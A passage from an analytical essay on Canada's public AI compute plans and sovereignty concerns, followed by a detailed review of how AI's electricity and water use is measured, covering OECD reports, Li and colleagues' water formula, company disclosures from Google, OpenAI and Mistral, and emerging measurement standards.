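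The public supercomputer is further off, although Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen had urged the government to act "in months, and not wait years". When the Government of Canada (2025) opened the access fund, it announced a budget of up to C$705 million for the supercomputer. ISED now offers about C$890 million over seven years to a university, a non-profit organisation or a consortium led by either (*Program guide*). Applications closed on 1 June 2026. At the end of October, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government would name the builder "early in the new year" (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). ISED wants substantial service within 18 months of signing a contract, so researchers can expect the machine in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

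Canada has also taken up the remaining option. On 30 October 2026 it became the 39th participating state of EuroHPC (EuroHPC JU, *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*, 2026). Canadian researchers and businesses can now apply for time on European machines, including JUPITER in Germany. This could help researchers well before their own supercomputer exists, although they will compete with applicants from 38 other countries.

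The government's newest promise, made in the November 2026 federal budget, is to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of "sovereign" compute. It plans to use guarantees and offtake agreements, which are commitments to buy a facility's output before the facility is built. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister, told Scott that this addresses a chicken-and-egg problem. A data centre developer needs large advance commitments to get a loan, and lenders prefer a rich foreign customer to a Canadian start-up. Ali Asaria of the company Transformer Lab said that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price."

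If Asaria is right, the companies' problem has changed since the 2024 consultation, when they worried more about cost than availability. A subsidy helps a company that can find compute but can't afford it. When there is nothing left to rent, subsidised customers mostly bid against one another and against everyone outside the scheme. Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen had asked the government to model this side effect in advance. The offtake agreements are better suited to a shortage because they pay for new supply.

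### Canadian money and American operators

Dobbs warned in his post that cloud subsidies could lock Canada into foreign providers. The first big grant under the strategy drew the same criticism. Cohere, a Toronto company that makes language models for businesses, is receiving up to C$240 million towards a C$725 million project in Cambridge, Ontario. It will be the main tenant of a data centre there that the American company CoreWeave builds and operates, according to ISED's *Strategic Response Fund* statement. Unpublished's *Cohere Is Canada's Biggest AI Hope. Why Is It So American?* (2025), a repost of a *Walrus* magazine article, treats the deal as a sign of how heavily Cohere relies on American technology.

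The deal puts chips on Canadian soil and gives a Canadian developer first use of them, but an American company runs them. ISED has set a stricter standard for the public supercomputer. The system must be in Canada, and Canadian organisations must own or contractually control the core equipment and decide who uses the system. The access fund's 80 percent rate also depends on who owns the provider. Canadian funding has therefore come to depend on ownership as well as location.

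Other critics object to public compute in general. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, whom Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen quote, wrote of the American plans that the gains should "accrue to the many and not just the few." The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that has compared public compute schemes in several countries, likewise argues that governments should tie such schemes to public benefit. Much of the money for a supercomputer goes to chip makers, so the public return depends on who gets time on the machine and what they do with it. Canada's plan for a separate organisation to provide training and user support partly addresses this, but the country has not yet shown how it will divide the time between researchers and companies.

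### Seeing, directing and enforcing

Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen also want compute in Canada because it would give the country more influence over how AI is governed. They take this idea from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim (who also contributed to the OECD's blueprint) and colleagues. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than AI's other ingredients, data and algorithms, because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and comes from very few suppliers. Anyone can copy an algorithm for free, whereas a cluster of 100,000 chips takes up a large building, needs its own power supply, and can serve only a limited number of users at once.

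Governments can use these properties in three ways. They can see what developers are doing, for example by requiring reports on large training runs. They can direct resources, as Canada does with its subsidies. And they can enforce rules by denying chips or computing time to those who break them, as the United States does with its export controls.

Canada has invested almost entirely in directing resources, and its listed supercomputers would be of little use for the other two purposes. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Running together at their benchmark speed, all ten Canadian entries on the 2023 list would have needed almost eight years to perform that many. A Canadian regulator looking for the largest training runs has to look in commercial data centres, most of which are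 abroad.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this approach. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so increasingly capable models fall outside a rule that applies only above a fixed amount of compute.

### Location, ownership and chips

According to the OECD's post on the geography of compute, a government has legal power over machines on its territory. In their study of compute sovereignty, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish this from two other kinds of control, which depend on the nationality of the cloud provider and of the company that supplies the accelerators. Which kind matters most depends on the threats a government is worried about.

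Location matters most for a government that wants to regulate. Canadian inspectors can enter the data centre in Cambridge, and a Canadian court can order its operator to cut off a customer. The threat of being cut off works less well against a developer who can take a training run abroad than against a company that has more trouble leaving because it serves Canadian users or holds data that must stay in Canada.

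If the concern is foreign interference, ownership matters more. The operator controls the accounts, can cut off a customer's access from its head office, and must obey its home country's laws. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data that a US company controls even if the data is stored abroad. The essay *Canada's AI Moat Is a Mirage* applies this to CoreWeave's site in Ontario. How often authorities would make such demands is a separate question. Customers can protect stored data by encrypting it and keeping the keys, but encryption doesn't help if the operator switches off the machines.

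Limits on chip supply take effect more slowly and are the hardest to escape. A country that loses access to new accelerators can keep using the ones it has, but it falls behind with each new generation. China is the clearest example. It has large cloud providers of its own and had the most regions with GPUs in the 2023 count, but location and ownership did not make up for the missing chips, and no provider advertised an H100 in any of those regions.

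Canada can use its funding to influence where compute is located and who owns it, but it cannot control the supply of chips. ISED accepts this by allowing foreign-made hardware in the public supercomputer and asking only that contracts limit the risk of lock-in. In its guide, ISED also warns applicants that the latest GPUs have become much more expensive and that prices may keep fluctuating. The C$890 million is fixed, so the number of chips it buys will depend on manufacturers' prices.

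## Measuring AI's energy and water use

Data centres need electricity and water as well as chips. The blueprint largely leaves this subject to an earlier OECD report, *Measuring the Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Compute and Applications* (2022), which reviews what companies and researchers had measured by then. Three later posts on *The AI Wonk* are mostly about water use, for which the OECD had found especially little data.

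### The footprint of the equipment

The OECD distinguishes the direct effects of AI hardware from the indirect effects of what people do with AI. The direct effects arise in four stages:

| Stage | Main effects | What the OECD found |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Mining, chip making, construction | About 20 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2015, or 15 percent of data centres' emissions |
| Transport | Fuel for ships, aircraft and lorries | Less than 5 percent of an AI system's lifetime emissions |
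| Operation | Electricity and water | 200–250 terawatt-hours (TWh) for all data centres in 2020, or 1 percent of the world's electricity |
| Disposal | Toxic waste, polluted air and groundwater | About 12 million tonnes of waste from all computing and communications equipment |

Most of these figures cover computing in general. The OECD found AI-specific indicators only for operation, and mainly for energy and emissions. Only a third to a half of data centre operators compiled any figures on water.

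Production accounts for a larger share of emissions as operators buy clean electricity. At Google, the share from the value chain, which includes suppliers, rose from 45 percent in 2016 to more than 90 percent in 2020. The OECD thinks this is probably because reported emissions from electricity fell.

AI's indirect environmental effects can be good, as when it helps a grid operator manage wind power, or bad, as when it helps an oil company find more oil. A rebound effect may also shrink efficiency gains, because people use more of a service when it becomes cheaper. The OECD cites estimates that AI could cut global emissions by 4 percent (PwC) or 5–10 percent (Boston Consulting Group) by 2030, but notes that consultancies often don't disclose their methods. Subtracting such estimates from AI's direct footprint would not give a meaningful net effect.

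The OECD recommends common measurement standards, more data from governments and companies, and separate figures for AI and general computing. It also wants researchers to look beyond operational energy use and emissions, and to pay more attention to emerging economies, where it expects disproportionate harm. Because these recommendations are all about measurement, a government that followed them would still have to decide how much water a data centre may take and who gets less in a drought.

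### The water formula

The first of the posts, *How much water does AI consume?*, starts by distinguishing water withdrawal from water consumption, which people often confuse. Withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a source. Consumption is the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates. If a power station takes 100 litres from a river for cooling and returns 93, it has withdrawn 100 litres and consumed 7.

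The post also divides AI's water use into three scopes. Scope 1 is water for cooling at the data centre, scope 2 is water for generating its electricity, and scope 3 is water for making the hardware.

A data centre can have Scope 1 water use even if it cools its chips with liquid in a closed loop, as many new ones do. The loop consumes no water, but the heat still has to leave the building, often through a cooling tower that evaporates water. The tower can recirculate the remaining water only a few times before minerals build up and the operator has to replace it. With good-quality water, about 80 percent of what the tower takes in evaporates, according to *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The paper's method and figures also appear in the post.

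The formula covers consumption in scopes 1 and 2:

Water = server energy × onsite water per kWh + server energy × PUE × offsite water per kWh

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. It appears only in the second term because the power station must also supply electricity for cooling and to cover losses, whereas operators measure onsite water per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of server energy.

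Suppose that servers use 1,000 kWh, the site evaporates 0.5 litres of water per kWh, the PUE is 1.2, and power stations consume 3 litres of water per kWh. Onsite water use is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 litres, and offsite water use is 1,000 × 1.2 × 3 = 3,600 litres. The total is 4,100 litres.

The post calls this calculation "quite simple", and an operator can meter the servers and the onsite water, but the offsite figure is harder to determine. Li and colleagues use a US average of 3.14 litres per kWh, but they also cite a newer figure of 4.35 from a US national laboratory report.

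### GPT-3 and the forecast for 2027

The later post, *There are many ways to minimise water use related to AI operations*, cites an estimate that GPT-3 consumed 16.9 millilitres of water to write 150 to 300 words in an average American data centre in 2023. Cooling used 2.2 millilitres and generating the electricity used 14.7. The formula gives the same result with Li and colleagues' inputs of 0.004 kWh per answer, 0.55 litres of water per kWh onsite, a PUE of 1.17 and 3.14 litres per kWh offsite.

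The decimals make the estimate look more exact than it is. GPT-3's developers had written that 100 pages of output took about 0.4 kWh, and Li and colleagues assumed one request took a hundredth of that, or 0.004 kWh. They add that the true amount could be several times higher, since a later model of similar size used about 0.016 kWh per request. With the newer figure for power stations' water use, even 0.004 kWh gives nearly 23 millilitres of water per request.

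GPT-3 is so old that the estimate is now mainly of historical interest. The later post suggests that efficiency gains have probably reduced water use per answer. The published version of the study, *Making AI Less ‘Thirsty’*, warns that some newer models could use much more, especially when they reason at length before answering. Both can be true, because a short answer from a small model takes far less computation than an hour of work by a reasoning model.

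The first post also has a forecast that AI might withdraw 4.2–6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027, about half of what the United Kingdom withdraws in a year or more. Li and colleagues explain how they reached it:

1. They took a 2023 estimate that AI would use 85–134 TWh of electricity in 2027.
2. They multiplied this by a PUE of 1.1, which gave 93.5–147.4 TWh.
3. They multiplied the result by 43.83 litres, the average withdrawal per kWh at American power stations. This gave 4.10–6.46 billion cubic metres.
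4. They added 0.11–0.16 billion for cooling at the data centres.

About 98 percent of the forecast is therefore water that passes through power stations, which return most of it. Li and colleagues forecast consumption of only 0.38–0.60 billion cubic metres. Readers can easily confuse withdrawal with consumption. *AI's thirst for water* (2025), on the UK government's sustainable computing blog, gives 6.6 billion as AI's "water usage" under a heading about water consumption, although the consumption forecast is at most one-eleventh of that.

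The first post makes a similar mistake when it compares AI's water consumption with Denmark's water withdrawal. Li and colleagues avoid this comparison because their source for national water use has no consumption figures.

### Place, season and the grid

Data centres' water use looks small in national totals. According to the later post, American data centres withdrew about 35 billion gallons (130 billion litres) for cooling in 2023, or 0.3 percent of the public water supply in the contiguous states. In Virginia, which has an unusually large number of data centres, they accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the state's water withdrawal.

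In at least a couple of small municipalities, data centres can use 30 percent or more of the local water supply. In Newton County, Georgia, some companies have asked for more water per day than the whole county uses during a summer heatwave. A data centre in Arizona can use nearly twice its monthly average in a summer month, when households and farms also need more water.

The source of the water matters too. Cooling towers often use drinking water, while power stations typically use other sources. Of the 16.9 millilitres for a GPT-3 answer, the 2.2 for cooling might therefore matter more to the data centre's neighbours than the 14.7 for electricity, which may come from a river in another county. The total is fine for accounting but of little use to a water utility.

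Both posts count the water used to generate electricity and treat location as important, but they recommend different remedies. The first recommends that developers publish each model's water use on its model card, a fact sheet about the model. Developers could then run work at times and places where it takes less water, or use a smaller model in a dry region. The later post gives more of the responsibility to data centre operators and the electricity sector. Operators can choose dry cooling or recycled water, and store water or cooling capacity for hot days. Power companies can build more wind and solar, which need very little water.

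I find the later post's remedies more useful for a place like Newton County, which has to choose cooling systems and pipes before anyone knows which models will run there. Moving work is an attractive option for training, but it is harder to combine with policies for domestic compute, since a country that wants the machines at home has fewer places to send it.

### Saving water or cutting carbon

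Operators can almost eliminate onsite water use with dry coolers, but these usually need more electricity. If the data centre in the invented example switches to them and its PUE rises from 1.2 to 1.4, its onsite water use falls from 500 litres to zero. Its offsite water use rises from 3,600 to 4,200 litres, so the total goes up by 100 litres. It also uses another 200 kWh of electricity, which adds to its carbon emissions if the power comes from fossil fuels.

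On a grid using only 0.5 litres of water per kWh, the same switch would cut the total from 1,100 litres to 700. A town short of drinking water might want dry coolers in either case. The later post accepts that evaporative cooling is the better choice for now where water is plentiful and the grid runs on coal.

The location where AI uses the least water may be a bad one for other reasons. According to the first post, AI's water consumption across Microsoft's data centres ranges from 1.8 litres per kWh in Ireland to 12 in Washington state. Washington relies heavily on hydropower, which emits little carbon but loses a lot of water to evaporation from reservoirs. But the OECD reports that data centres already used 11 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2021.

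Timing raises the same problem. Running work at midday can use solar power, but cooling towers evaporate more water in the heat. Li and colleagues compared the carbon and water intensity of Virginia's electricity over five days in April 2022 and found a correlation of only 0.06, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together. An operator who schedules work to cut carbon can't assume it also saves water.

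### Claims from the OECD and IEEE event

On 12 February 2025, the day after the French AI Action Summit ended, the OECD held an event with IEEE, an engineering association that also writes technical standards. The post *The hidden cost of AI* summarises what the speakers said there without naming them or their sources.

One speaker said that for some models the environmental impact of inference exceeds that of training after 50 million uses. This is plausible, but the number varies between models. Li and colleagues use figures of 1,287 MWh for training GPT-3 and 0.004 kWh per answer, at which inference would overtake training in energy use after about 320 million answers.

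Speakers also said that AI was not the main driver of growth in global electricity demand, and that demand from electric transport was growing faster. Newer figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA) support the first claim. Data centres used 415 TWh in 2024, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts their use at 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of world demand. World consumption grew by 3 percent to 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Data centres therefore used 1.7 percent of the world's electricity in 2025 and accounted for about 8 percent of that year's growth in consumption.

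This is still a big change from 2022, when the OECD described data centres' energy use as almost flat. One forecast in its report was that they would use 783 TWh by 2030, well below what the IEA now expects.

AI's share of data centre electricity use is growing fastest. Jones (2026) reports in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* that electricity demand from AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent in 2025. According to the later water post, AI uses 15 percent of data centres' electricity. If this was true in 2024, AI used about 62 TWh that year, and growth of 50 percent would have brought it to 93 TWh in 2025. That is already within the 2023 forecast's range for 2027, although the growth figure is for AI-focused data centres, which are not quite the same as AI work.

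One speaker said that many companies estimate their water use from their energy use, with errors of up to 500 percent. Water use per kWh varies enough among Microsoft's data centres to produce errors this large. Applying the Washington rate to a data centre in Ireland would overestimate its water use by about 570 percent, while applying the American average would overestimate it by about 140 percent. An error of 500 percent is therefore probably not typical of a company that chooses its average with some care.

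Another claim was that making hardware accounts for 30 percent of AI's water consumption and operating it for 70 percent. I would not rely on these figures. Li and colleagues left manufacturing out of their GPT-3 estimate because they could not find enough public data.

### What companies have disclosed

In the summer of 2025, Google, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI published environmental figures per request. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for Google's chatbot, Gemini, and cites those that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in a blog post. Mistral AI published its figures in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025).

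| | Google | OpenAI | Mistral AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Median text prompt to Gemini | Average ChatGPT query | Answer of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words) |
| Electricity | 0.24 watt-hours | 0.34 watt-hours | No figure |
| Water | 0.26 ml | 0.3 ml | 45 ml |
| Greenhouse gases | 0.03 g | No figure | 1.14 g |
| What the water figure covers | Onsite cooling | No explanation | Operation and hardware manufacture |

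Mistral's reported water use per answer is 170 times Google's, partly because Google leaves out the water used to generate its electricity. Including it, at the American average of 3.14 litres per kWh, would add about 0.75 millilitres to Google's figure, for a total of about 1 millilitre. The remaining gap could come from manufacturing, the local grid, the length of the answers or the efficiency of the models, but the published figures are not detailed enough to separate these.

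The companies also count carbon differently. Google uses market-based accounting, which gives it credit for the clean energy it buys. Mistral uses the location-based method, which counts the emissions of the local grid. Google's location-based rate for 2024 was 345 grams per kWh, compared with 94 after the credits. At the higher rate, a Gemini prompt would emit about 0.09 grams instead of 0.03.

Google's account of electricity use is the most detailed. Elsworth and colleagues metered the machines that serve Gemini and included idle machines, ordinary processors and cooling. Counting only the AI chips, in the most efficient data centres, would have given 0.10 watt-hours. But the researcher Mytton points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that the Google team calculated water use and emissions from averages across the company's data centres. The water figure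 is therefore estimated from energy use, the method that the speaker at the OECD event had criticised.

The median is also unsuitable for working out a total. Elsworth and colleagues chose it because a small share of prompts uses far more energy than the rest and would pull up the mean. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would leave out most of that extra energy, as well as training, which Google excludes. Mistral gives a total of 281,000 cubic metres of water for training its Large 2 model and 18 months of use, which is closer to what a government would need.

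Per-prompt figures also go out of date quickly. Google reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. Total energy demand can still rise, however. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* finds that electricity per AI task is falling rapidly while more people use AI.

### Standards for measuring the footprint

The OECD and IEEE planned to use the results of their event in P7100, a standard that would make such figures comparable. According to the IEEE's project page, *Standard for Measurement of Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, P7100 will cover energy, carbon and water for both training and inference. It will also describe how to separate AI from general computing, as the OECD recommended in 2022. IEEE authorised the project in June 2024 and lists it as active, meaning the working group is still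 developing the standard. Arti Garg, who had advised the OECD's expert group, chairs the working group.

Other organisations have moved faster. *AI finally has an environmental report card*, an unofficial guide, reports that ITU approved the L.1801 standard in February 2026. The European standards body ETSI had a final draft of its *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026) by April. With several standards in circulation, companies may be able to choose the one that suits them best.

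Experts from ISO, ITU and IEEE are working with the OECD and UNESCO to prevent conflicts between standards. Their joint plan, the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026), calls for figures on both water withdrawal and consumption, and for separate reporting of training and use. It also acknowledges that most AI work shares data-centre hardware with other computing, and that publishing a standard does not ensure its use.

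The European Union already requires some disclosure. Providers of general-purpose models must document their energy use under the AI Act, as The Decoder reports, and a 2023 directive requires data centres to report on their consumption and effects on water. Chatham House's *AI water usage requires governments to rethink their approach to water* (2026) cites the directive as an example to follow and notes that 84 percent of proposed UK data centres are in areas that may be short of water by 2040. Planners there will need to know how much water each data centre would use on a hot day, which they can't work out from an annual total or a figure per prompt.
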